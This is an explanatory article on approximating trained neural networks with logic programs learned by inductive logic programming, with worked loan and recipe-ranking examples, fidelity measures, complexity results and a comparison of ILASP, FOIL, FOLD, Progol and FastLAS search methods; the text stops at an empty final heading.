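# Approximating neural networks with learned logic programs: fidelity and the cost of the search

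## How a network's answers become a logic program

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network may diagnose patients or rank recipes well, but a list of thousands of weights doesn't explain any particular output. One remedy is to build a second model, usually called a surrogate, that reproduces the network's outputs and is simple enough to read.

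A surrogate can be a logic program, which is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that learns such programs from examples. The examples usually come from observations of the world, but they can also come from a trained network, in which case each example pairs an input with the network's output. The rules that ILP learns from these pairs describe the network's behaviour, and whether they also describe the world depends on how accurate the network is.

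### The network as an oracle

Several early methods for extracting rules from a network searched for them directly. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) instead treated rule extraction as a learning problem, because a network can quickly label any number of new inputs. Their follow-up, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced Trepan, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a network's outputs. Craven and Shavlik call the component that supplies those outputs an "oracle". The learner sees only the output the oracle returns for each input. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the same restriction for a yes/no network $f$, where one can feed in an instance $x$ and observe only $f(x)$.

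Sometimes only a network's outputs are available because another party owns it. Weights are also less useful than they look. Craven and Shavlik discuss older algorithms that needed every hidden unit to behave roughly like an on/off switch and typically produced rule sets far too complex to read. A method that uses only outputs works with any architecture. Trepan could even extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to inspect.

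The training data may also be sensitive or unavailable, as Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*. They learned rules from networks that predict people's food preferences. Their procedure needs the trained network and unlabelled inputs, which one can generate artificially if one knows what an input looks like.

Another benefit is that the network can label as many cases as the learner needs. An ordinary decision-tree learner splits its data at every branch, so it chooses the lowest branches based on only a few cases. Trepan uses the network to label more. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before each split.

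The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a vocabulary, meaning the predicates (named properties and relations) that the rules may use.
2. Sample inputs from the range that matters for the task.
3. Run the network on each input and record its output as the label.
4. Give the labelled inputs to an ILP system, which searches for a small program that yields the same labels.
5. Sample fresh inputs, label them the same way, and count how often the program and the network agree.

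Most of the human judgement goes into the vocabulary and the sampling. The vocabulary need not match the network's input features, and often should not, since those may be unreadable. But the vocabulary limits what any rule can express. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". If the vocabulary consists only of the presence or absence of image patches, no explanation can refer to the colour tone.

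When Trepan needs an artificial input, it draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. It therefore needs some access to the training data, even though it treats the network as a black box. Because this sampling ignores correlations between features, it can produce combinations that the network was never trained on. A surrogate that copies the network's outputs for these combinations is still faithful, but those outputs may be of no interest to anyone.

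### Facts, rules and the learning task

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, use a small example about birds that shows all the parts of an ILP task. Somebody already knows the following:

```
bird(alvin).   bird(betty).   bird(charlie).
penguin(doris).
bird(A) :- penguin(A).
```

The first four entries are facts, and the last is a rule. The sign `:-` means "if", and the capital letter is a variable that can stand for anything, so the rule means "A is a bird if A is a penguin". These lines are the background knowledge, the facts and rules given to the learner before any examples. The examples are that Alvin, Betty and Charlie fly (positive) and that Doris does not (negative).

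A learner might first try `flies(A) :- bird(A).` This covers the three positive examples, but it also makes Doris fly, because the background knowledge turns every penguin into a bird. A repaired rule is

```
flies(A) :- bird(A), not penguin(A).
```

where the comma means "and", and `not` means "there is no way to derive that". Now the program gives the right answer for all four animals. In the terms that Cropper and Dumančić use, a program is complete if, together with the background knowledge, it entails every positive example, and consistent if it entails no negative one.

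Without some restriction the space of possible programs is infinite. A language bias restricts it. In practice this is a list of declarations that fix which predicates may appear in the conclusion of a rule (its head), which may appear among the conditions (its body), and how many times. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, set out the task for their own system, ILASP, in these terms. The declarations determine a finite set $S_M$ of all permitted rules, the rule space. Any subset of $S_M$ is a program the system could return, and the collection of all those subsets is the program space. Given background knowledge $B$ and examples $E$, the task is to find

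$$H \subseteq S_M \quad \text{such that } B \cup H \text{ covers every example in } E,$$

and, among the programs that manage it, to find the shortest, counting literals (a literal is one predicate with its arguments, with or without `not`).

### A network with three inputs

Suppose a bank has a very small network that approves or refuses loans. It receives three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady income, whether somebody stands guarantor, and whether the applicant has an old unpaid debt. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, it computes

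$$1.7\cdot\text{income} + 0.9\cdot\text{guarantor} - 1.2\cdot\text{debt} - 0.6$$

and approves the loan if the result is positive. The person extracting the rules does not see this formula. They see only the last column of the table below. Three yes/no inputs allow eight combinations, so it is possible to query all of them.

| Income | Guarantor | Debt | Score (hidden) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
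| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.8 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | approve |

If the language bias allows `approve` in the head and the three inputs in the body, and each input can appear plain, appear with `not`, or be absent, there are 27 possible rules. A program is any set of these rules, so there are about 134 million possible programs.

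Start with rules that have one condition. `approve :- income.` wrongly approves the applicant with an income and a debt but no guarantor. `approve :- guarantor.` wrongly approves the applicant with a guarantor and a debt but no income. `approve :- not debt.` approves somebody with nothing at all in their favour. Every other one-condition rule also approves at least one case that the network refuses, so the learner has to go to two conditions. Three such rules never approve a refused case, and between them they catch all four approvals:

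```
approve :- income, guarantor.
approve :- income, not debt.
approve :- guarantor, not debt.
```

No shorter program in this language reproduces the network's answers. The network approves the applicant with only an income, the applicant with only a guarantor, and the applicant with all three inputs at 1. Any two of these applicants share just one input value, and a rule with only that condition would approve someone the network refuses. Each of the three therefore needs its own rule, with at least two conditions. The whole program is equivalent to "approve if at least two of these hold: income, guarantor, no debt". This is a fair description of what the weights do, obtained without inspecting them.

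Small changes to the set-up change the result, and the same effects turn up at full scale.

Without `not` in the language, an extra fact can never block a rule, so every rule that approves the applicant with only an income also approves the same applicant with a debt added. The same is true for the applicant with only a guarantor. Any program the learner picks will therefore disagree with the network on at least two of the eight inputs, and more queries won't change this.

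Another option is to add a predicate to the background knowledge, such as `backed`, which holds for anyone with an income or a guarantor. Two rules then suffice: `approve :- backed, not debt.` and `approve :- income, guarantor.` The length of a program therefore depends partly on the network and partly on the predicates available to the learner. However, Cropper and Dumančić report that irrelevant background knowledge hurts learning in practice, since each extra predicate enlarges the space to search.

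If the sample omits the applicant with all three inputs at 1, the shortest program that fits the other seven consists of the two rules containing `not debt`. That program refuses the eighth applicant, whom the network approves. Nobody can query a real network on every input, so agreement on the training sample proves little by itself. The last step of the procedure therefore uses fresh inputs.

Finally, the learner may leave some examples uncovered. Law and colleagues let the user attach a penalty to each example. ILASP then minimises $|H|$, the length of the program, plus the penalties of the examples it fails to cover. They introduced this for mislabelled data. A network that always gives the same output for the same input has no noise of that kind, but its behaviour may be too irregular for any short program to match. The penalties then determine how much length the learner will add to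 cover more examples. In the loan example, the exact program has nine literals, so it scores 9. If every example carries a penalty of 1, a program with no rules scores 4 because it misses four approvals, and no program scores lower. With penalties of 5, the exact program has the lowest score, and the next best program scores 10.

### Rules that rank

Some networks compare items instead of classifying them. The food-preference networks take two recipes and output which one a given person would prefer, or that the preference is uncertain. To imitate this, a logic program must be able to express that one option is better than another, which answer set programming allows.

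Programs like the loan example have one set of conclusions. An answer set program can have one, several or none. Consider a coin:

```
heads :- not tails.
tails :- not heads.
```

The set containing only `heads` is stable because `tails` is absent, so the first rule produces `heads`, and nothing produces `tails`. The set containing only `tails` is stable for the same reason. Both are answer sets. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019), the standard for the language, gives an exact test. A candidate set is an answer set if it satisfies the rules whose conditions hold in it and no smaller part of it satisfies those same rules. The set with both `heads` and `tails` fails because neither rule's condition holds in it, which leaves no rules to satisfy, so the empty set satisfies them too.

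A weak constraint adds a cost to an answer set. Here are two for recipes, where `value(stewing, V)` means that stewing has importance V in the recipe:

```
:~ value(stewing, V). [V@2]
:~ value(vegetables, V). [-V@1]
```

The bracket holds a weight and, after the @ sign, a priority level. Stewing costs V at level 2. Vegetables cost minus V at level 1, so they earn V. Lower cost is better. Compare two recipes:

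| Recipe | Stewing | Vegetables | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Under the standard, a level matters only when all the levels above it are tied. At level 2, B has a penalty of 0 and A has a penalty of 1, so B is preferred regardless of A's vegetables. A would be preferred if level 1 came first.

Fossemò and colleagues describe the order of priority levels in two conflicting ways. In one sentence they minimise the cost at level 1 first and then at level 2, but shortly afterwards they compare costs at the highest level where two answer sets differ. The second description is correct. Calimeri and colleagues define the order that way, and *Learning Automata-Based Complex Event Patterns in Answer Set Programming* (2022) describes the same order. Law and colleagues also use it in an example about planning journeys, where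 the user's top priority (avoiding walks through areas with a lot of crime) is at level 3, bus rides are at level 2 and walking distance is at level 1. The mistake doesn't affect the accompanying example in Fossemò and colleagues' paper, but it would matter to anyone using a learned program to find out which ingredient counts most.

ILASP learns weak constraints from ordering examples, each of which records that one item is better than another, worse, or tied with it. Positive and negative examples don't help, as ILASP's *Specifying a Learning Task* explains, because they can only specify what should or should not be an answer set, and weak constraints only rank answer sets, without changing which ones exist. When an item has several answer sets, the user must also choose between a brave ordering, which has to hold for at least one pair of answer sets, and a cautious one, which has to hold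 for every pair. A journey or recipe given as a plain list of facts has a single answer set, so the two are equivalent.

Each comparison that the network makes becomes one ordering example. Suppose it outputs "B over A" for the recipes above. A program that only penalises stewing fits this output, and so does one that only penalises vegetables. Suppose the network also outputs "C over B" for a recipe C with no stewing and vegetables at 3. Penalising vegetables gives the wrong order for this pair, and penalising stewing alone gives a tie. Rewarding vegetables alone explains C over B but would put A above B. If the bias allows only weights of V or minus V, the learner must penalise stewing and reward vegetables, with stewing on the higher level, because on a shared level A's vegetables would outweigh its stewing.

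The learned program compares two recipes. Fossemò and colleagues treat the recipe with the lower cost as preferred, and equal costs as "uncertain". The program therefore has the same three possible outputs as the network, so one can compare their answers for each pair.

### When a program counts as an explanation

The loan example already showed that closeness to the network and brevity pull against each other. The best single rule matches the network on six of the eight inputs, the best pair of rules on seven, and three rules match it on all eight. Fossemò and colleagues turn this into two definitions. Let $f$ be the network, $\mathcal{T}$ the class of candidate surrogates, and $A$ a region of the input space. Let $L(T, f, A)$ measure how badly a surrogate $T$ reproduces $f$ on $A$, and let $\Omega(T)$ measure how complex $T$ is, for instance by its number of rules. For a chosen tolerance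 $\varepsilon$, the surrogate $T$ is an approximation of $f$ on $A$ if

$$L(T, f, A) \le \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T', f, A) + \varepsilon,$$

which is to say that no other candidate does better by more than $\varepsilon$. It is an explanation of $f$ on $A$ if, in addition, $\Omega(T) \le \kappa$ for a chosen limit $\kappa$.

In the loan example without the predicate `backed`, $L$ is the share of inputs where the program and the network disagree. If $\varepsilon$ is zero and $\kappa$ is two rules, no explanation exists, because only programs with three or more rules reach the minimum. If $\varepsilon$ is raised to one eighth, the best two-rule program qualifies as an explanation.

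The definition, though, measures $T$ against the best candidate in the class, which may itself be a poor match for the network. Without `not` in the language, every candidate disagrees with the network on at least a quarter of applicants. The single rule `approve :- income.` achieves this minimum, so it counts as an explanation with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\kappa = 1$. Fossemò and colleagues say in their informal gloss that agreement should be high, but the inequality does not require it, so agreement has to be checked directly.

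Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same answer, whereas accuracy is the share on which a model gives the correct answer. Measuring fidelity doesn't require correct labels, which is convenient when the test inputs are artificial and nobody knows their labels. The surrogate is meant to match the network, so one with perfect fidelity also reproduces every mistake the network makes on the test inputs.

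Fidelity can be higher or lower than accuracy, and Craven and Shavlik report a case of each. On data about heart disease, Trepan's trees agreed with the network on 94.1% of test examples but gave the right answer on only 81.8%. The network was right on 84.5%, so a faithful copy could not be right much more often. On a task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene), the trees' fidelity was 85.7% and their accuracy 87.6%, while the network was right on 90.6%. With only two possible answers, one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree, so the percentages imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of the examples, with the reverse on about 8.7%. Somebody who wanted a good promoter detector would welcome those 5.7%, but somebody who wanted to know what the network does should count them as errors.

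High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If a network refuses 95% of applicants, a program with no rules agrees with it 95% of the time. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how much the network's outputs varied across the test inputs.

### The whole range, or one input

The definitions do not specify the region $A$, which determines whether a surrogate is global or local. A global surrogate is meant to match the network over all inputs that matter for the task, while a local surrogate is meant to match it only near one chosen input $x^*$. Fossemò and colleagues formally define the local region as the ball of all inputs within some distance $r$ of $x^*$.

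Shrinking the region makes learning easier, because a boundary that curves across the whole space may be nearly straight within a small patch. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, where coverage is the size of the region. Reducing coverage allows a simpler surrogate at the same fidelity, or a more faithful one at the same complexity, but the surrogate then applies to fewer cases. If the region contains hardly any cases besides $x^*$, a reader learns little more from a perfect rule than the network's output for $x^*$.

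The size of the region can reverse the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a network on a toy dataset with two features and two interlocking half-moon shapes, picked one input, and fitted linear classifiers to the network's labels inside circles of different sizes around it. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle and negative in the smaller ones, so whether the feature counted for or against a class depended on the choice of radius.

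LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, follows the oracle procedure on a small scale. To explain the network's output for one piece of text, it makes many copies with random words missing, runs the network on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a linear model that may use only a handful of words, and those words and their weights are the explanation. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the input $x$. ILASP similarly minimises a sum of program length and penalties. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters near one input may not matter elsewhere. Because the copies are random, the explanation is also somewhat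 uncertain even for the input it explains. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty.

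## What theory says about the cost of searching for a program

Once the network has labelled the sampled inputs, an ILP system has to find a small program that gives the same labels. This search takes most of the computation, because even a modest vocabulary allows an enormous number of programs, while labelling another input with a small network takes almost none.

### Counting the programs

With $n$ permitted rules there are $2^n$ possible programs, so the 27 rules in the loan example gave about 134 million. The language bias that Fossemò and colleagues wrote for their recipe task is still short enough to count by hand.

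Each recipe has a category from 1 to 5 (starter, first course and so on) and 23 numeric features: cost, difficulty, preparation time, 12 ingredient groups and eight preparations such as stewing. A weak constraint may mention at most one numeric feature and at most one category. Its weight can be 1, −1, V or −V, where V is the feature's value, and it sits on one of five priority levels. That gives

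- 23 × 4 × 5 = 460 constraints with a feature alone,
- 23 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 2,300 with a feature and a category,
- 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 with a category alone, where there is no V to use as a weight.

Negated features add nothing. ILASP requires every variable to appear in some condition without `not`, and a constraint with only one numeric feature has nowhere else to put V. The total is 2,810 weak constraints, and the number of theories with at most five of them is

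$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{2810}{k}\approx 1.5\times 10^{15}.$$

A computer that tested a million theories a second would need about 46 years. With no limit on the number of constraints, the program space has $2^{2810}$ members, or about $10^{846}$.

The published set-up makes these figures somewhat uncertain. The appendix with the language bias declares only V and −1 as weights. Declaring V also permits −V, which makes three, and the fourth comes from a worked example elsewhere in the paper. The appendix allows eight preparations, but the dataset description gives nine.

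Many of the 2,810 constraints are also useless. Every recipe lists a value for every feature, even if the value is zero, so a constraint such as `:~ value(stewing, V). [1@2]` adds 1 to the cost of every recipe and can't affect any comparison. A constraint that combines this condition with a category has the same effect as one with the category alone. Leaving out all such constraints would cut the number of theories about thirtyfold and would lose only a roundabout way of making a category count more than once on the same level.

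| Assumptions | Weak constraints | Theories of up to five |
|---|---|---|
| 23 features, four weights | 2,810 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 24 features, four weights | 2,930 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 23 features, three weights | 2,095 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 23 features, useless constraints left out | 1,430 | 5.0 × 10¹³ |

The limit of five constraints is also an assumption. Fossemò and colleagues set the ILASP parameter `#maxp` to 5 and describe it as the maximum number of weak constraints in a theory, but elsewhere they treat it as the number of priority levels. The second description is correct, since the ILASP manual, *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2017), defines `#maxp` as the number of priority levels a program may use and `#maxv` as the number of variables allowed in any one rule. Neither parameter limits the number of constraints in a theory.

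A third parameter, `#max_penalty`, does limit the size of the program, and ILASP's *Mode Declarations* gives its default as 15. A weak constraint counts one for each of its conditions, so the default allows up to fifteen constraints with one condition each, and about $10^{29}$ theories. But without dimensionality reduction, the theories that ILASP learned from the two larger recipe samples averaged exactly 5.0 constraints. A cap of five probably applied, although the printed listing doesn't contain one.

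The number of theories with exactly five constraints grows roughly as the fifth power of the size of the rule space, so doubling the rule space multiplies the number of such theories by about 32. Each extra numeric feature adds 120 possible constraints. Extra examples don't change the program space, but they make each program slower to check.

These counts overstate the number of different rankings. Only the order of the levels matters, so two constraints on different levels can occupy any of ten pairs of levels without changing how they rank the recipes. A good search method is designed to avoid visiting all ten.

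### What the complexity theorem proves

Counting the candidate programs shows how much work it would take to try them all. A better method might skip nearly all of that work, and complexity theory studies how much any method can skip. In the main result for ILASP, *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) proves that deciding whether a propositional task (one without variables) has a solution is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$-complete.

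NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size. For example, a filled sudoku grid is easy to check, even though filling it in may be hard. $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ is the class in which the checker may also repeatedly call a hypothetical subroutine that solves any NP problem in one step.

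ILASP tasks need the helper because of negative examples. One suitable answer set is enough to show that a proposed program covers a positive example, but to show that it covers a negative example, one must establish that no answer set matches it, and there may be exponentially many to rule out. Whether a matching answer set exists is an NP problem, so the helper can settle it. Cautious orderings are difficult for the same reason, because they must hold for every pair of answer sets. "Complete" means that these tasks are as hard as anything in the class, because every other problem in $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$ translates into one of them in polynomial time.

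The recipe task is easier than the theorem's worst case because it has no negative examples or cautious orderings, and each recipe has a single answer set. A theory can be checked by adding up each recipe's cost and comparing the two costs in every pair. Deciding whether a theory of a given length fits all the comparisons is therefore in NP.

Finding the shortest theory that fits a network's comparisons between recipes is hard in the worst case, because it includes the NP-hard problem of set cover, which is to find the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Set cover can be written as a ranking task in which each element is a recipe and each set is a feature, with value 1 if the set contains the element and 0 otherwise. The task also includes a plain recipe with zeros everywhere, which the network prefers to all the others. A theory that fits these comparisons must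 penalise at least one feature of every other recipe, so the features penalised by the shortest such theory correspond to the smallest cover.

These results concern the hardest inputs of each size. If P differs from NP, as most researchers believe, no algorithm solves every such task in polynomial time. The results don't determine how long a particular task takes, or how long tasks take on average when the examples come from a trained network. Logical satisfiability was the first problem proved NP-complete, yet solvers routinely handle industrial instances with millions of variables. A network whose behaviour follows a few simple preferences may also be an easy case, but the theorem can't be used to check whether it is.

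NP-hardness also does not prove that a problem takes exponential time. Even if no polynomial algorithm exists, the running time could grow faster than every polynomial but slower than every exponential. To argue for exponential time, people usually also assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each mention three yes/no variables, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables and some constant $c > 0$.

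The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, found by an internal Claude model and formalised in the proof checker Lean. Here $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

None of this makes ILP faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm stops being an exhaustive search only on inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. But the refutation does remove a standard argument that learning time must grow exponentially, so anyone who makes that claim now needs measurements or an argument about a specific algorithm.

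Every version of ILASP lists the whole rule space before it starts searching. If each of $b$ conditions can appear plain, appear with `not` or be absent, there are $3^b$ rules to list, so the time is exponential in $b$ whatever the examples look like. This argument covers only some tasks. In the recipe task, for example, constraints have at most two conditions, so the rule space grows only in proportion to the number of features.

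### Adding one rule at a time

The cheapest methods never consider whole programs. FOIL, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990, builds one rule at a time and never revises it. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds the condition that best separates positive from negative examples. Let $q_0$ be the share of positive examples among those the rule covers before the addition, and $q_1$ the share after it. If the longer rule covers $p$ positive examples, the score is

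$$p\,\log_2\frac{q_1}{q_0}.$$

FOIL adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers no negative examples. Then it sets aside the positive examples the rule covers and starts another rule for the rest.

On the loan example, the empty rule covers four approvals and four refusals. Adding `income`, `guarantor` or `not debt` leaves three approvals and one refusal, for a score of 1.75 each. If FOIL breaks the tie by taking `income`, adding `guarantor` then removes the last refusal and completes the first rule, which leaves two approvals uncovered. `not debt` now scores best, and `income` completes the second rule. The third rule is `guarantor, not debt`. FOIL finds the shortest exact program after scoring about 30 additions, in a space of 134 million programs.

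FOIL's search won't always succeed. Suppose a network approves applicants who have either an income or a guarantor but not both. Each condition on its own leaves as many approvals as refusals, so every score is zero, even though two conditions together would decide the outcome. If the data also contain twenty irrelevant inputs, chance patterns in the sample will probably determine which condition FOIL adds first, and it can't undo a bad choice.

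The FOLD family, which Farhad Shakerin, Gopal Gupta and colleagues began in 2017, applies the same greedy idea to rules with exceptions. FOLD first learns a general rule from plain conditions. If adding more conditions no longer helps, it swaps the positive and negative examples and learns a rule for the exceptions. In the bird example this gives

```
flies(A) :- bird(A), not ab(A).
ab(A) :- penguin(A).
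```

where `ab` stands for "abnormal" and is a predicate that the learner invented. Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. FOLD-R++ and FOLD-SE, two later members of the family, work on tables with numeric columns, which is the form that most inputs to small networks take.

The running time of greedy covering is roughly proportional to the number of rules, times the conditions per rule, times the candidate conditions, times the examples. None of these factors is exponential. However, greedy covering doesn't guarantee that the program it finds is the shortest or the most faithful one available. If it returns a rule set with 80% fidelity, that result alone doesn't show whether the vocabulary or the search limited the fidelity.

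### Searching below a single example

Progol, which Stephen Muggleton described in 1995, and Ashwin Srinivasan's Aleph search more thoroughly for each rule. They pick one positive example, called the seed, and construct the most specific rule that covers it. The conditions of this rule state everything about the seed that the background knowledge and the language bias allow. Any rule worth considering for the seed is more general than this one, so the systems only have to search among rules whose conditions come from it.

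Take the loan applicant with an income, no guarantor and no debt as the seed. The most specific rule is

```
approve :- income, not guarantor, not debt.
```

The current seed's conditions have eight subsets, while the full rule space has 27 rules. Of the eight, `income, not debt` covers the most approvals (two) without approving anyone the network refuses. The system keeps that rule, sets aside the two approvals it covers, and picks a new seed.

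The reduction in search is much larger with relational data. When rules can mention the parts of a molecule and the bonds between them, the language bias may allow an enormous number of conditions, but only some of them are true of any one molecule. Those $b$ true conditions still have $2^b$ subsets, so the length of the most specific rule largely determines how much searching is needed. Richer background knowledge makes that rule longer. Aleph lets the user limit the length of a rule and the number of candidates it examines.

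If no cap interferes, the method finds the best rule for the seed according to its scoring function. It does not guarantee the best program, because the best rules for each seed in turn may not form the best set, and a different order of seeds can produce a different program.

Both kinds of covering depend on new rules leaving earlier successes intact. The rules in the loan example have this property, because a new rule can only approve more applicants. Law and colleagues point out that programs lack this property if a new rule can undo an earlier conclusion. Weak constraints also lack it.

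In the three-recipe example from the previous section, the network prefers B to A and C to B. A and C both have more vegetables than B, and only A involves stewing. A covering method might explain the first preference with `:~ value(vegetables, V). [V@1]`, which penalises vegetables. To explain the second, it could add a level 2 reward for vegetables, which overrides the penalty. C now beats B, but so does A, so the program no longer explains the first preference. Choosing all the constraints together avoids this problem.

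### Solving for the whole program

ILASP turns the learning task into another answer set program. Each answer set of that program represents a candidate solution, and the general-purpose solver Clingo searches for the shortest one. If the search finishes, the program it returns is optimal, meaning that no shorter program in the program space covers all the examples. Law and colleagues proved this for ILASP2 in 2015. If the optimal program still has poor fidelity, the cause must be the language bias, the examples or the objective, not a search that stopped too early.

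The price of the guarantee depends on the version. Law and colleagues developed each version to remove a bottleneck in the one before.

ILASP1 searches for programs in order of length, shortest first. At each length it finds every program that covers the positive examples but violates a negative one, adds a separate constraint to exclude each of these programs, and then checks whether any program that covers the positive examples remains. To learn the rules of a small sudoku from 283 possible rules, it had to exclude 332,437 programs before it found a solution.

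ILASP2 excludes programs by the reason they fail. For example, if a candidate permits a board with two 1s in the same row, ILASP2 records that board and excludes every program that permits it. On the same sudoku task, it needed only nine such reasons and finished about 700 times faster. The two algorithms solve the same $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{NP}}$-complete problem, so no one could have predicted the difference from the theorem.

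To determine when to stop searching, ILASP2 gives a program of length $n$ a score of $2n$ if it has a violation and $2n+1$ if it doesn't. Clingo minimises this score, so it returns the programs of each length that have violations before those that don't. The first time the lowest score is odd, no program of that length with a violation remains, and the returned program is a shortest solution.

Violations arise only from negative examples and cautious orderings. The recipe task has neither, so ILASP2's main improvement doesn't help there. The number of examples matters more, because the program that ILASP1 and ILASP2 pass to Clingo grows in proportion to it, and the program's size has a large effect on solving time.

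ILASP2i keeps that program small by adding examples only when it needs them. It finds the shortest program for the examples collected so far, looks through the full set for one that this program gets wrong, adds it to the collection and repeats. On the loan example the loop might go like this:

| Shortest program so far | Next applicant it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| no rules | income only: approve |
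| `approve.` | nothing at all: refuse |
| `approve :- income.` | income and debt: refuse |
| `approve :- income, not debt.` | guarantor only: approve |
| the same rule and `approve :- guarantor.` | guarantor and debt: refuse |
| `income, not debt` and `guarantor, not debt` | all three: approve |
| the exact three-rule program | none |

The loop used six of the eight examples. With hundreds of examples, many of them redundant, the saving is much greater. Law and colleagues compare the procedure to active learning, in which a learner proposes an answer and an oracle returns a counterexample, but ILASP2i looks for counterexamples only among the examples it already has. With a neural network as the oracle, one could also sample new inputs until the program and the network disagree.

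The method works less well if the learner may leave examples uncovered at a penalty. The penalty for one counterexample may then be too small to justify changing the program, so ILASP2i may have to collect many similar ones before their combined penalties are large enough. With many such examples it is often slower than ILASP2. ILASP3 therefore translates each counterexample into conditions on the program, such as "it must include at least one of these rules". It then checks which other examples depend on the same conditions, so that a program which fails them incurs all those penalties at once. The resulting estimate of a program's total score, where lower is better, is never too high. Once the estimate is exact for the program with the lowest estimate, that program must be optimal.

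The table, based on a summary by Law and colleagues, lists the first version that handles each source of cost. Later versions also handle it.

| Source of cost | First version to cope with it |
|---|---|
| Negative examples | ILASP2 |
| A large number of examples | ILASP2i |
| Many examples that may be left uncovered at a penalty | ILASP3 |
| A large rule space | none of the four |

ILASP3's conditions can become very large because they must describe exactly which programs cover an example. In 2020, Law and colleagues were developing ILASP4, which uses conditions that every covering program meets but that some other programs may meet too. It may find the same counterexample twice, but each round takes much less computation. Like the other ILASP versions, it starts by listing every rule, so a large rule space remains a problem.

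### When no short program fits

If a network's answers follow no short rule exactly, ILASP can leave some of them uncovered at a penalty, as in the loan example. With a penalty $w_i$ on each example $i$, it minimises

$$|H| + \sum_{i \text{ not covered}} w_i.$$

An example without a penalty is compulsory.

The ILASP manual shows the effect on the sudoku task, where the full set of rules has a length of 26. One positive example shows a legal board, and three negative examples each show a repeated number, the first in a row, the second in a column and the third in a block. If each of the four examples has a penalty of 10, ILASP returns an empty program, which misses only the positive example, because the penalty of 10 is less than the rules' length of 26. If the positive example's penalty rises to 100, ILASP learns all the rules. If the penalties of the negative examples then drop to 1, 4 and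 4, ILASP omits the constraint for the first of them, because the constraint's length of 3 is greater than the penalty of 1 for leaving it out.

For global explanations, Fossemò and colleagues gave every comparison a penalty of 1, so ILASP minimises the number of disagreements plus the length of the theory. With $N$ comparisons, an extra condition is worth including only if it raises agreement on the training sample by more than $1/N$, which is 2.2 percentage points with 45 comparisons but only about half a point with 190. A larger sample therefore favours longer theories, even if the network and the penalties stay the same. Anyone comparing theories from samples of different sizes should scale the penalties to compensate.

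Unequal penalties can make some answers matter more than others. For local explanations, Fossemò and colleagues want ILASP to prioritize comparisons close to the one they are explaining. They set each penalty to $\pi_Q$, which they define as the distance from that comparison. But the formula as printed penalizes ILASP most for missing the most distant comparisons. A penalty that decreases with distance would prioritize the close ones, as they intend.

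The objective also explains why ILASP sometimes returns an empty theory. Such a theory gives every recipe the same penalty, which counts as "uncertain". If the network is uncertain about nearly all the comparisons in a local sample, the empty theory already matches those, and covering the few exceptions may not justify the added length of a constraint. Fossemò and colleagues report empty theories for 5–10% of the comparisons they tried to explain locally, mostly where the network was uncertain about 90–95% of the sample.

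### Avoiding the full list of rules

FastLAS, which Law and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids listing the full rule space, the bottleneck that the ILASP versions share. It uses the examples to construct a smaller set of rules that is guaranteed to contain at least one optimal program, then solves the task over that set with a single call to Clingo. The result is still guaranteed to be optimal, and the computation required depends on the size of the smaller set, which is often many orders of magnitude smaller than the full rule space.

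FastLAS handles a narrower range of tasks. The original version can't learn recursive rules (rules that refer to their own conclusions) or invent new predicates, and it can learn only predicates that the examples mention directly. Classifying loan applicants fits within these limits.

Fossemò and colleagues report that FastLAS does not yet support learning weak constraints from ordering examples, so they chose ILASP for ranking recipes despite its higher computational cost. They consider the weak constraints worth the extra computation because a reader can see from them which features the network trades off against each other.

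### Pruning with failed programs

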